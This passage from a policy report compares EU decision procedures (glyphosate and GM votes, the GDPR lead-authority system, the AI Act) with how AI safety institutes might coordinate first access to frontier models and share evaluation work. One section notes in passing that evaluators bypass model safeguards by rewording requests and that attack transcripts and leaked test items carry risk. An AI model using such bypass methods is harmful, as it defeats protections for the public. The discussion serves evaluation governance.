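| Abstained | Germany 19%, France 15%, Italy 13%, Netherlands 4%, Belgium 3% | 5 | 54% |
| Against | Austria 2%, Croatia 1%, Luxembourg under 1% | 3 | 3% |
| In favour, at most | All others, including Spain and Poland | 19 | 43% |

Even on that assumption, the supporters had more than the 15 states they needed but only 43% of the population, far below the required 65%. An abstention does not count as a vote in favour, so it hurt the proposal as much as a vote against would have. But it did not help the opponents, who had three states and 3% of the population, far short of a majority for rejection. If Germany had voted yes, support would have risen to about 62%, still too little, but Germany and the Netherlands together would have been enough.

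Under the treaty, a blocking minority must include at least four states, so the three largest countries cannot block a measure by themselves. If Germany, France and Italy had abstained and the other 24 states had voted yes, the proposal would have passed with states representing about 53% of the EU population in favour. If Malta, with about 0.1% of the population, had also abstained, the proposal would have failed.

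Germany abstained because its governing parties disagreed about glyphosate, and divided German coalitions usually abstain in Brussels. France abstained because it wanted tighter limits on glyphosate use. Abstaining let both governments avoid responsibility for a controversial decision that they expected someone else to make.

The Commission said in a statement on the day of the vote that, with no majority for or against renewal, it had to decide before the approval expired on 15 December (European Commission, 2023). The law did not dictate which decision it should make. It chose to renew for ten years, relying on the assessments by EFSA and the European Chemicals Agency, and formally adopted the renewal on 28 November. The conditions include a ban on spraying glyphosate to dry out crops before harvest (DW, *EU extends approval of the weedkiller glyphosate by 10 years*, 2023).

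An earlier vote on the same chemical shows how much one large country matters. In November 2017 the appeal committee approved a five-year renewal, with countries representing just over 65% of the EU population in favour. It passed because the German agriculture minister, Christian Schmidt, had Germany vote yes over the environment minister's objection. The science had changed little in the weeks since the previous deadlock.

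Opponents have also gone to court. The German foundation Aurelia Stiftung challenged the one-year extension of 2022, and in February 2025 the EU's General Court held that such extensions are meant to be exceptional and that the Commission must examine whether the company seeking renewal contributed to the delay. Environmental groups challenged the ten-year renewal separately in 2024. Courts can therefore still review whether the Commission used its power lawfully after a committee deadlocks.

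### Repeated deadlock over genetically modified food

EU member states vote on genetically modified food and animal feed several times a year, whereas glyphosate comes up for renewal once every few years. The European Commission wrote in 2017 that the member states had never reached a qualified majority for or against a draft authorisation, and that the appeal committee always repeated the first committee's result.

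Little had changed by 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) lists ten GM drafts, mostly for varieties of maize, that the Commission adopted in 2024 after both committees had ended in "no opinion" on each. It adopted them between two and four and a half months after the first vote, so the deadlock's main effect on applicants was delay.

The European Parliament regularly objects to draft measures, but it has little power at this stage. In November 2024 it passed eight resolutions against authorisations of genetically modified products, but the Commission had already adopted seven of the authorisations. Even a timely resolution only obliges the Commission to review its draft and explain whether it will keep, change or withdraw it.

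Governments may find a disagreement like this easier to accept if they can opt out of the common decision. Since 2015 an EU directive has let member states ban growing GM crops on their territory even after the EU has authorised them, and many have done so. The deadlocks over GM food and feed continue because no similar opt-out exists for imports.

In 2016 the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, complained that governments unable to decide about glyphosate were forcing the decision on the Commission. Tired of taking the blame, the Commission proposed reforming the appeal committee in February 2017. The European Commission's *Amendment of Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2017) would have let the chair call a further meeting at ministerial level if the committee reached no opinion. It would also have made each country's vote in the committee public and, provided that most member states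 took a position, counted only the votes for and against.

Under that counting rule, the appeal committee would almost certainly have approved glyphosate in 2023, because the countries voting against it represented only 3% of the population. Germany and France would have had to choose between voting no and letting the proposal pass. The reform mainly targeted governments' incentive to abstain, which explains why those governments were not keen on it.

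In December 2020 the European Parliament agreed its negotiating position on the proposal, which covered what to do when committees fail to agree. Three years later, its position and the Council's were still far apart. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as European Law Blog's *The Proposal to Reform Comitology is Dead. Long Live Comitology!* (2025) reported.

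### How rare open deadlock is

The committee deadlocks over glyphosate and GM food are famous partly because deadlocks are unusual. The European Commission counted 334 committees in 2023, which gave 2,039 opinions. Only 31 of these, about 1.5%, were "no opinion". One was negative, on how to label two novel food ingredients, and the Commission withdrew the draft.

Few drafts reach the appeal committee. An appeal gives governments a few more weeks and a more senior audience, but it rarely changes anyone's mind or leads to an agreement. In 2023 the committee discussed 22 drafts, 21 on health and food safety and one on transport. It reached no opinion on any of them, and the Commission adopted all 22. It also reached no opinion on any draft in 2022 or 2024.

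The high rate of agreement should be discounted somewhat because many of the votes are routine. In 2024 the committee on medicines for human use gave 415 positive opinions and handled 415 written procedures, but met only three times. In the written procedures, officials who said nothing were counted as agreeing. The figures also leave out any draft that the Commission weakened or dropped after sounding out the members, so we can't use them to distinguish real agreement from successful pressure by members beforehand.

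### Whether the committees deliberate or bargain

Scholars have argued for almost three decades about why the committees agree so often. Christian Joerges and Jürgen Neyer gave the more hopeful answer in *From Intergovernmental Bargaining to Deliberative Political Processes* (1997). Drawing on interviews with participants in the EU's work on foodstuffs, they concluded that delegates came to behave less as national negotiators and more as officials solving a shared problem. The delegates met regularly over years and argued from scientific evidence. They often could not predict which countries would gain from a technical rule, so they had little to bargain over. EU law also helped, since a government that wanted an exception had to justify it with reasons that other countries, and ultimately a court, could accept.

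Interviews are weak evidence of whether committee delegates bargain or deliberate, because few officials would describe themselves as haggling. Mark Pollack's *Control Mechanism or Deliberative Democracy?* (2003) looked instead at the committee procedures governments choose when they write EU laws, and argued that they choose stricter ones where they most want to control the Commission. If delegates reasoned their way to the best answer, governments would have little cause to fight over the voting rules. But this evidence is about how governments design committees, and officials may still deliberate inside a committee designed for control.

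Jens Blom-Hansen and Gijs Jan Brandsma surveyed Danish and Dutch committee members for *The EU Comitology System* (2009) and found both styles, in proportions that varied by committee. That is probably the best answer available, and it fits the voting record. When the same governments vote on a GM draft twice within about two months and deadlock both times, nobody seems to have persuaded anybody. By contrast, the section of the food committee that handles novel foods gave 104 opinions in 2024, all positive. Governments come to the meeting with settled views on GM crops, but few have one on a new sweetener.

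In *Learning from Difference* (2008), Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin focus more on what happens after the vote than on the vote itself. They describe a cycle they found in several areas of EU policy, including food safety, drug approval and energy. Members agree on broad goals and ways of measuring progress, and national authorities pursue the goals in their own way. The authorities then report their results, other members review them, and everyone revises the goals and methods based on what they have learned. In this account, differences between members are useful because they show which approach works. Sabel and Zeitlin also describe a "penalty default", a fallback rule so unattractive to everyone that it pushes them to cooperate.

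Their evidence is a broad set of case studies, which show more convincingly that such arrangements exist than that they cause better results. Tanja Börzel objected in *Experimentalist Governance in the EU* (2012) that these arrangements depend on the shadow of hierarchy, meaning that officials cooperate voluntarily because an authority could impose a decision if they did not. The glyphosate case fits this objection fairly well, since the Commission could always have imposed a decision. The Network has no such authority above it, so it can copy the cycle of reporting and revision more easily than the pressure that keeps members taking part.

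### The AI Act's committee and scientific panel

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies the committee procedure to AI, including general-purpose models, the category that contains frontier models. Article 98 creates a committee of member-state representatives that follows the examination procedure. The Commission must consult it on, for example, the implementing acts that set out how evaluations of general-purpose models will work and how independent experts will take part.

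The Act does not forbid the Commission to adopt a draft after the committee gives "no opinion". If the committee deadlocked over evaluation rules, the Commission could therefore adopt the draft unless at least 14 states opposed it or it concerned the protection of health or safety. Lawyers could dispute whether the health or safety exception covers evaluation rules, because frontier models are tested largely to protect people from harm. If the exception applied, the draft would go to the appeal committee.

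The Commission can make some technical choices without a committee vote by the member states. For example, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws, and the Commission can change that number by delegated act.

Scientific advice comes from a separate panel of independent experts, established under Article 68. The panel advises the AI Office on which models pose systemic risk, helps it develop evaluation methods and can alert it to dangers. The Commission used the committee procedure to create the panel in March 2025, through Implementing Regulation 2025/454, which allows up to 60 members. The panel will supply much of the technical advice for later measures. Member states' representatives vote on the rules without the experts and do not write the experts'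 advice.

The main rulebook for general-purpose models, a voluntary code of practice, was written differently. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and companies, researchers and civil society groups commented. Under the Act, if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself through implementing acts. The drafters missed their original deadline in May but published the code on 10 July, and the Commission declared it adequate on 1 August, one day before the fallback date. The fallback seems to have acted as a penalty default, although the drafters might have finished that summer anyway. The Commission can also use an implementing act to give a code general validity within the EU, which would again require a committee vote.

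### Writing and updating the Network's methods

The Network's guidance rests on agreement among its members, so the Network cannot copy the qualified majority vote. Weighting votes by population would be especially odd, because the EU, with nearly 40% of the members' combined population, could block any decision under a 65% rule, while the United States, where most frontier developers are based, could not. But several other parts of the committee procedure would work without binding votes.

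The most useful feature of the EU committee procedure is that it separates technical drafting from political decisions. EFSA assessed glyphosate, and the governments' failure to agree did not reopen its assessment. The Network's list of open questions, published by the AI Security Institute, mixes technical and political questions. How to test a whole AI system, including its tools and safeguards, is mostly a technical question, because the members already agree that evaluators should do it and lack only a good method. How much to publish about a test that could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability is largely political, because governments differ over secrecy and national security.

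A small group of evaluators from several institutes could draft the answer to the first question and publish it under their own names, while the heads of the institutes would handle the other. The drafters should ask every objector for written reasons and publish a reply to each, much as the chair of an EU committee must explain what became of members' suggestions. The aim is to expose political objections presented as technical ones. The Commission chairs its committees without a vote, but the UK is both the Network's coordinator and a member. It would therefore be sensible for the institute that chairs a drafting group to stay out of the final decision on that group's text.

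The Network also needs a default for deadlock, since it has no Commission to decide. If the old method stays in force until everyone agrees on a new one, any member can keep an outdated test in use by objecting. A better default for test methods would be to publish the new version as provisional and list which members disagree and why. Nobody would have to use it, so objectors would lose little. Any proposal that requires an institute to spend staff time or disclose confidential information should instead lapse unless that institute agrees.

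Suppose a drafting group proposes that testers should keep increasing the computing budget in every cyber test until the model's score stops improving. The group circulates the text for four weeks, with silence counting as acceptance. Seven members accept it, two do not reply and one objects that it lacks the computing resources. In the EU's written procedure that member could insist on a meeting, and the Network should allow the same. The group might then add a clearly labelled version that uses less computing and has a fixed budget. If the member still objected after the meeting, the Network would publish the method as provisional, together with the objection. A weakness of this approach is that members may stay silent because they have not read the text, so the published version should distinguish active acceptance from silence.

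Each method should have a review date. The expiry of the glyphosate approval forced governments to look at the evidence again, but a ten-year interval would be far too long for an AI test, given how much models improved on the UK institute's simulated networks between April and December 2026. Cyber tests could reasonably be reviewed every six months, or sooner whenever a model succeeds on every run. Methods for testing how models behave in different languages could probably be reviewed once a year.

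The one-year extension of glyphosate's approval suggests that officials tend to prolong old approvals when a review runs late. If the Network misses a review date, it should label the method out of date until someone has checked it, but let institutes keep using it with that label.

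## Choosing which institute tests first, with the GDPR's lead authority

Even if every institute used the same test methods, one of them would usually have to test a new model first, because there is little time before a release and a developer can support only a limited number of outside teams at once. In September 2026, the United States and the United Kingdom disagreed about who should go first. EU privacy regulators have managed a similar problem since 2018, when the GDPR began to apply and put one national authority in charge of each cross-border case.

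### The one-stop-shop

Under the EU's 1995 privacy directive, several national authorities could investigate the same company for the same conduct, each by its own standards. Gentile and Lynskey (2022), in *Deficient by Design?*, explain that this encouraged companies to shop for a lenient regulator and left Europeans with different protection depending on where they lived. The GDPR, which replaced the directive, introduced the "one-stop-shop" system of lead authorities to address these problems.

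A company's main establishment, which determines its lead authority, is normally its central administration in the EU. If a different EU office decides why and how the company uses personal data, and can put those decisions into effect, that office counts instead. A company can therefore pick its regulator by moving the people who make these decisions, but not by registering an address. If two authorities claim the same case, the EDPB decides between them.

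Other authorities have a say if the company also has an office in their country, if the case is likely to affect people there substantially, or if they received the original complaint. For a large online service, this can involve authorities in all 30 countries that apply the GDPR (the 27 EU members plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

The lead runs the investigation, but it must exchange all relevant information with these authorities and try to reach consensus. It must send them its draft decision without delay, give them four weeks to object, and take "due account" of their views. The final decision binds every authority, whether they agreed on it or the EDPB settled a dispute, so the company faces one outcome instead of thirty.

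### Norway's temporary ban on Meta

A slow lead authority could leave people unprotected, so Article 66 of the GDPR lets another authority act alone in exceptional circumstances, when it sees an urgent need to protect people in its own country. Its measures apply only there and last at most three months. It must give its reasons to the other authorities concerned, the EDPB and the Commission, and it can ask the EDPB to order permanent measures.

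Norway used this route against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, whose lead authority is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. In December 2022 the EDPB decided that Meta could not rely on its contract with users to justify advertising based on their behaviour, and the Irish regulator ordered Meta to comply. On 14 July 2023 the Norwegian regulator, Datatilsynet, temporarily banned Meta from using Norwegians' data for such advertising on the basis of its contract or its "legitimate interests", another legal ground in the GDPR. Meta could still show these adverts to people who consented.

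Meta asked the Oslo District Court to suspend the ban and lost, according to GRIP's *Norwegian Data Protection Authority wins against Meta in court*. Datatilsynet began fining Meta one million kroner (about $97,000) a day from 14 August, according to The Local's *Norway to fine Facebook owner Meta one million kroner a day* (2023). The fine could run only until 3 November, which capped it at 82 million kroner, or about $8 million. Meta could easily have afforded that, and a regulator acting alone in a small country had little else to threaten it with.

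The EDPB applied more pressure. Datatilsynet asked it on 26 September to order measures for the whole area, and on 27 October the EDPB instructed the Irish regulator to impose a ban, which it did on 10 November. The EDPB (2023) added that Ireland had missed the legal deadline for answering a Norwegian request for assistance, which was enough on its own to create a presumption of urgency. Datatilsynet said the decision affected some 250 million users, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Facebook owner faces EU ban on targeted advertising, Norway says*.

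In less than four months, a ban in Norway, a country of 5.5 million people, led to one covering 30 countries. But the Norwegian ban lapsed on 3 November, a week before Ireland acted, and the matter would have ended there if the EDPB had lacked the power to instruct Ireland, as lead authority, to act.

Regulators cannot easily use Article 66 to get around a lead authority they disagree with, either. In May 2021, according to a note on the legal site JD Supra, Hamburg's regulator provisionally banned Facebook from using German WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes. The EDPB declined to order permanent measures because it did not find the case urgent enough, and asked the Irish regulator to investigate.

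### Ireland and Luxembourg

Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok have their main EU establishments in Ireland, and Amazon has its own in Luxembourg. These two countries have less than 2% of the EU's population but have imposed about two-thirds of GDPR fines by value. By January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's annual survey, European authorities had imposed about €7.1 billion in fines since 2018, including about €4.04 billion by Ireland. Luxembourg's total is almost entirely a €746 million fine on Amazon from 2021, which the company has contested in court.

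The main complaint about Ireland has been delay, even though those sums suggest strict enforcement. In 2021 the European Parliament expressed "deep concern" that the Irish regulator had not yet decided several complaints filed on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported later that year that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. Other authorities could comment on a draft decision, but in most cases the regulator had gone years without producing one.

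The Irish regulator disputed the group's figures and published its own. It said that by the end of 2021 it had concluded nearly two-thirds of the cross-border complaints it had received as lead authority. Helen Dixon, who ran the regulator until 2024, argued that large inquiries take time because the companies are entitled to a fair hearing and will challenge any mistake in court. The two sets of figures are compatible, because a regulator can settle many individual complaints about access to an account while its large inquiries into a company's business model remain open for years.

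Critics also accuse companies of choosing Ireland because its regulator is lenient. Low corporate tax and English-speaking staff probably mattered more, since Google opened its Dublin office in 2003 and Facebook chose the city in 2008, years before the GDPR. But the Irish regulator still supervises companies that came for those reasons, and the Irish government has an interest in keeping them there.

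Gentile and Lynskey, two legal scholars, think that blaming particular regulators misses part of the problem, because the design itself has four flaws. Authorities handling the same case follow different national procedures. The lead authority has an outsized role and burden. People who complain have weak procedural rights, and countries may treat similar conduct differently. The first two flaws would affect any network with a lead institute, however well-intentioned its members.

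*Regulation (EU) 2025/2518*, which applies from 2 April 2027, sets deadlines for the lead authority. The lead must pass relevant information to the other authorities within a week of getting it and send them a draft decision within 15 months. It can extend the 15-month limit once, by up to 12 months, but it must explain why and consider objections. If it misses the extended limit, any authority that had warned it of a need to act may take provisional measures in its own country, and the law will presume the urgency that Norway had to demonstrate.

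Suppose someone complains about a social network in April 2027 and the Irish regulator confirms on 1 June that it is the lead. Its draft is due by 1 September 2028, or by 1 September 2029 with the full extension. Other authorities would gain the presumption of urgency only after the second date. Because the presumption is tied to the extended limit, a lead that missed the first limit without asking for an extension might avoid it, although the others could still try to prove urgency. A late decision also remains valid. These rules are an improvement for privacy cases, but 27 months is far longer than a frontier model usually remains the latest.

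### ChatGPT, a service without a lead

The one-stop-shop applies only if a company has a main establishment in the EU. Otherwise, every authority with affected people in its country can take part, according to a note in the National Law Review. OpenAI had no EU establishment when ChatGPT became popular, so it had no lead authority.

Italy's regulator, the Garante, acted first. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The Garante listed changes that would end the ban, and OpenAI made several of them, including adding a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

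Other authorities had received complaints or were opening their own investigations, and nothing obliged them to reach the same conclusions as Italy. On 13 April the EDPB set up a task force to let them exchange information. The task force could not decide cases, and its report of May 2024 gave only preliminary views. One was that OpenAI could not shift responsibility for compliance onto users by warning them about what they typed.

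On 15 February 2024 OpenAI's Irish subsidiary became responsible for European users' data, so the Irish regulator became the lead authority for anything OpenAI did from that date. The national authorities kept the cases about its earlier conduct. In December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million, ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign and passed its file to the Irish regulator. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 while OpenAI appealed, and reportedly annulled it a year later.

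The case supports both sides of the argument over having a lead authority. Without one, a single authority got a well-known company to change its service within a month, which no Irish inquiry of the period matched. But Italians lost the service while their neighbours kept it, and the only fine that followed was overturned in court. There was again no lead authority in January 2025, when the Garante blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, whose owners maintained that European law did not apply to them.

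### A single central authority

A federal system can give the task to a central authority instead of choosing between national ones. The EU did this for general-purpose AI models. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules for developers of these models, which it does through its AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and access to a model, conduct its own evaluations, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

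National authorities can ask the Commission to use these powers, but no equivalent of Article 66 lets them regulate a model on their own. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the system's underlying model, the AI Office must supply the information it has within 30 days.

The GDPR's record influenced this choice, though probably indirectly. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in 2021, relied on national authorities, and negotiators added rules for general-purpose models later. In the meantime the EU had negotiated the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. The Commission had first proposed that a platform's home country take the lead there too, but governments worried about repeating the Irish bottleneck, and in November 2021 they agreed to give the Commission exclusive power over the special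 duties of the largest platforms. The AI Act followed a similar pattern. Its preamble gives a different reason, to make the best use of expertise gathered at EU level, which is also plausible because few national authorities could test a frontier model.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, moved further in this direction. The AI Office was already responsible for models. The amendments also made it the main supervisor of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, and of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot. National authorities kept supervision of some uses, such as policing and border control.

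Central enforcement removes the dispute over who leads, but it doesn't guarantee speed. The Commission opened proceedings against the platform X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. Central enforcement also concentrates political pressure on one office. The Network's members are unlikely to create a central authority, and even the EU's AI Office has powers mainly over models on the European market. For an unreleased model, the AI Office depends on the developer's cooperation almost as much as AISI does.

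### The first-access dispute of 2026

The US government began controlling access to frontier models some months before it quarrelled with Britain about testing them. In June 2026 it temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in practice barred foreign users from both (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The Commerce Department was concerned that users could get around the models' safeguards. On 2 June President Trump had also ordered a voluntary White House framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). By July, Constantin (2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

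On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards intended for cybersecurity and the life sciences and available only to approved organisations. Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) reported that only American organisations had vetted the model. This was the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI when releasing a model. The company said it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office replied only that AISI was still collaborating closely with Anthropic and other companies.

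On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report the next day. The request reportedly covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations on the day of the launches.

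The administration's stated reason was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' summary of the report in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This is a serious argument, because a model that finds security holes faster than people can fix them gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and every extra group with access adds some risk of a leak. But AISI is an ally's testing body, and British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones. Keeping AISI out meant fewer skilled people were looking for the holes.

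A senior official told Politico that the companies were American and that first review had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with events earlier in the month, when AISI tested OpenAI's Astra in the same week that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The US may have reviewed Astra first, or officials may have applied their policy unevenly.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision. Butcher (*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026) attributes the change to private lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and says that it restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Straits Times reported that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about the change (*US reverses course on Britain's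 testing of AI models*, 2026). AISI published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in December, which suggests that OpenAI, at least, is cooperating as before.

The gap was longer than the 17 days between the two newspaper reports, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 since 1 September. Butcher writes that the White House's request prompted this. If that is right, the request was at least three weeks old when Politico revealed it, and AISI had gone that long without a public explanation.

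The White House had in effect claimed the role of a GDPR lead authority without accepting a lead's duties. It set no public deadline for its review and did not publicly promise to share the results, and the British had no formal way to object. Press reports describe the measure as a request and cite no legal order. But after the June export restrictions, a company might reasonably treat such a request as close to an order.

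The decision also did not come from CAISI, the American member of the Network, so an agreement between institutes about who tests first would not have bound the office that made the request. Britain regained access through a minister's lobbying, which is slower and less certain for a government with less influence in Washington.

### Four ways to choose a lead institute

The Network could follow the GDPR and let the institute in the developer's home country test first. This is the easiest rule to apply and the closest to what the US government wants. The home government usually knows the company best, and it has legal powers over the company if a test reveals an urgent danger. But most leading developers outside China are American, so CAISI would lead almost all the testing, and any backlog there would delay everyone. The US would have a stronger conflict of interest than Ireland does, because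 its government regards its AI companies as a strategic asset.

A developer's nationality can be unclear too. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is in California. The GDPR's test, which looks for the office that makes the decisions, would help only if people agreed on which decisions counted. Developers in China have no home institute in the Network, so no institute would have the lead on their models, just as no data protection authority had the lead on ChatGPT before OpenAI established itself in Ireland.

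Another method is to choose by expertise, with a different lead for each kind of risk. The Network did something similar in the joint test of AI agents that it published in July 2025, in which Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and AISI led the work on cybersecurity. The EU's medicines regulator has used a comparable system for decades. Its scientific committee appoints one member to lead the assessment of each new drug and a second to make a separate assessment, choosing both partly for their expertise.

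This would produce better tests, and no single government would control the first look at a model. But risks overlap. If an AI agent breaks into a bank's network to steal money, both the cyber lead and the fraud lead could claim the case. A developer would also have to deal with several leads for one model, which removes the main advantage of a one-stop-shop. And an institute that always leads on biology will get better at it while the others fall behind, so after a few years nobody may be able to check its work.

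Rotating the lead would share the experience and prestige fairly. Rotation suits offices that most members could fill, such as the presidency of the Council of the EU, which passes to a new government every six months. Even there, governments work in groups of three so that plans survive the handover. Testing a frontier model leaves less room for error. A small institute might have to lead in the month when three major models arrived, and a developer could delay a release by a few weeks to get a less demanding lead. Kenya's or Canada's institute might chair the Network's meetings as well as any other, but it might not be able to run a test on the scale of Zero Energy at two weeks' notice.

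In parallel testing, two or more institutes test a model at the same time, so none has to wait for another. The American and British institutes did this before the releases of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Separate tests can reveal mistakes that one team would miss, but they cost more, take more of the developer's time and give more people access to sensitive findings. Ten institutes could not all test every model, so somebody would still have to decide which two or three took part. Parallel testing also needs the home government's consent, which Britain lacked in September.

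A combination would probably work best. The home institute could have a short head start for urgent security checks, which would address the strongest part of the American argument. After that, the institute with the most expertise in each risk would lead the testing for it. For the few risks where an error would be most dangerous, such as help with biological weapons, a second institute would test in parallel. If a developer has no home institute in the Network, the specialist institutes could start immediately. Rotation would still be useful for chairing meetings and keeping the register of who is testing what.

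### Duties and deadlines for the lead

The Irish experience suggests that the lead's duties matter more than how it is chosen. A slow lead would do limited harm if its priority expired automatically. The table compares the GDPR's rules for cases from April 2027 with rules the Network could adopt for the home institute's head start.

| | GDPR lead authority | Possible rule for a lead institute |
|---|---|---|
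| Telling the others | Within a week of receiving relevant information | Within one working day of getting access to a model |
| Time limit | 15 months for a draft decision | Ten working days for first checks |
| Extension | Once, up to 12 months, with reasons | Once, up to five working days, with written reasons |
| If the lead misses the limit | Others may act at home for up to three months | Others may start testing |

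Suppose an American developer gives CAISI access to a new model on Monday 1 March 2027. CAISI tells the other institutes by Tuesday. It tests alone until Friday 12 March, or until 19 March if it explains in writing that it has found a flaw in widely used software and needs time to get it fixed. AISI and the others can then begin, even if CAISI hasn't finished. Three weeks is about the longest sensible wait, because Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 only three weeks apart.

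Because developers control access, their access agreements with the institutes should state the opening date, as should the Network's rules. AISI would then get the model on 15 March unless someone intervened. A government could still ask for a longer delay, and the developer would probably agree. But the government would have to ask the company to break a written commitment, and the other institutes would know when that happened. In September, AISI's staff could not point to a date that anyone had missed.

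The hardest part of the GDPR to copy is Article 66. Norway could ban Meta's advertising at home because it had legal power over Meta there, but most institutes have no such power over developers. An institute that needed urgent access could ask the lead to share its place and, if the lead refused, publish a notice that it had not tested the model. The institute's government might then tell hospitals or power companies to wait before using it. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in September that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1, but institutes that depend on developers' goodwill may hesitate to embarrass them. The Network's coordinator should therefore routinely publish a list of who has had access to each model once the model is public.

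## Sharing evaluation methods and results

The other institutes can use a list of who has had access to a model to find out whom to ask, but the list does not include what the testers found or how they found it. The testers have to share their work for the institutes to learn this. They cannot share all of it, because some would help an attacker and some belongs to the developer.

### What institutes can share, from least to most sensitive

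Report templates are the least sensitive material for institutes to share. A template lists common headings, such as the model's version, the number of attempts and the uncertainty in the score, which makes reports from different institutes easier to compare. At worst, it encourages evaluators to leave out anything that does not fit the headings.

When an institute describes how it ran a test, other institutes can repeat the test or notice mistakes in it. But the more detailed the description, the more it could help an attacker. An attacker would learn little from a report that evaluators got past a model's safeguards by rewording their requests, but could copy the exact wordings if the report listed them.

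Sharing code means that each institute doesn't have to build the same test itself. In the joint test of July 2025, the British, Australian and EU institutes used an American version of a cybersecurity benchmark, although the United States did not take part. Shared code also spreads any bugs it contains, so the institutes' results can agree because they all have the same error.

Other evaluators need to see some of a test's items (its questions or tasks) to judge whether it measures what its designers think it does. But public items can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they have seen the answers. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute warns that developers can also use released items to generate similar training questions, so holding back a few items will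 not help much. The answer keys for items on weapons or hacking may also be dangerous in themselves.

A transcript records everything a model wrote and did during a test. Reading it is the best way to find out why a model failed and whether the test was broken. But a transcript of a successful attack includes the attack itself, and transcripts can also reveal a developer's trade secrets, such as hidden instructions to the model.

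Sharing evaluation results on an unreleased model would give other governments time to prepare, for instance by having hospitals update their software before a powerful hacking model comes out. But the results are commercially valuable, and a developer whose results leak may stop cooperating. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, adds that leaked results can point hostile groups towards lines of work they would not otherwise have thought promising.

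Access to the model itself is the most sensitive thing to share. It lets a second institute run its own tests, but if that institute held the model weights and someone stole them, the thief could run the model indefinitely without the developer's monitoring.

### The three joint tests

The Network has published three joint tests, which it ran mainly to compare methods rather than to judge the models.

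| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore, United Kingdom |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Four unnamed models in the main tests |
| Subject | Maths, reading, and questions in 14 languages | Safeguards in ten languages; cybersecurity | Agents: fraud and data leaks in nine languages; cybersecurity |
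| Size | Three public benchmarks | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts; about 130,800 cyber samples | 156 tasks per language; 119 cyber tasks, normally ten attempts each |

In the first exercise, a trivial difference in settings produced what looked like a real disagreement between the three institutes. They tested Meta's openly available model Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 96.4% in the American test and 94.8% in the British test, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

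The teams met every week, so they exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the limit on the length of the model's output and to how the software extracted its final answer. Either can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong, for example if the model reaches the limit before giving its answer. After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. If they had exchanged only their final scores, they might not have been able to tell which was right.

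On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text does not answer, the gap came from differences in prompting, not from a mistake. The model's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (how much of its answer was right) and recall (how much of the right answer it gave), was 82.7 in the United States' test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the United Kingdom's. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining its instructions, whereas the other two teams gave basic ones. Debugging could not close this gap because the teams had in effect measured how the model performs with basic instructions and how it performs with refined ones. The members learned more from comparing the scores than they would have from picking one.

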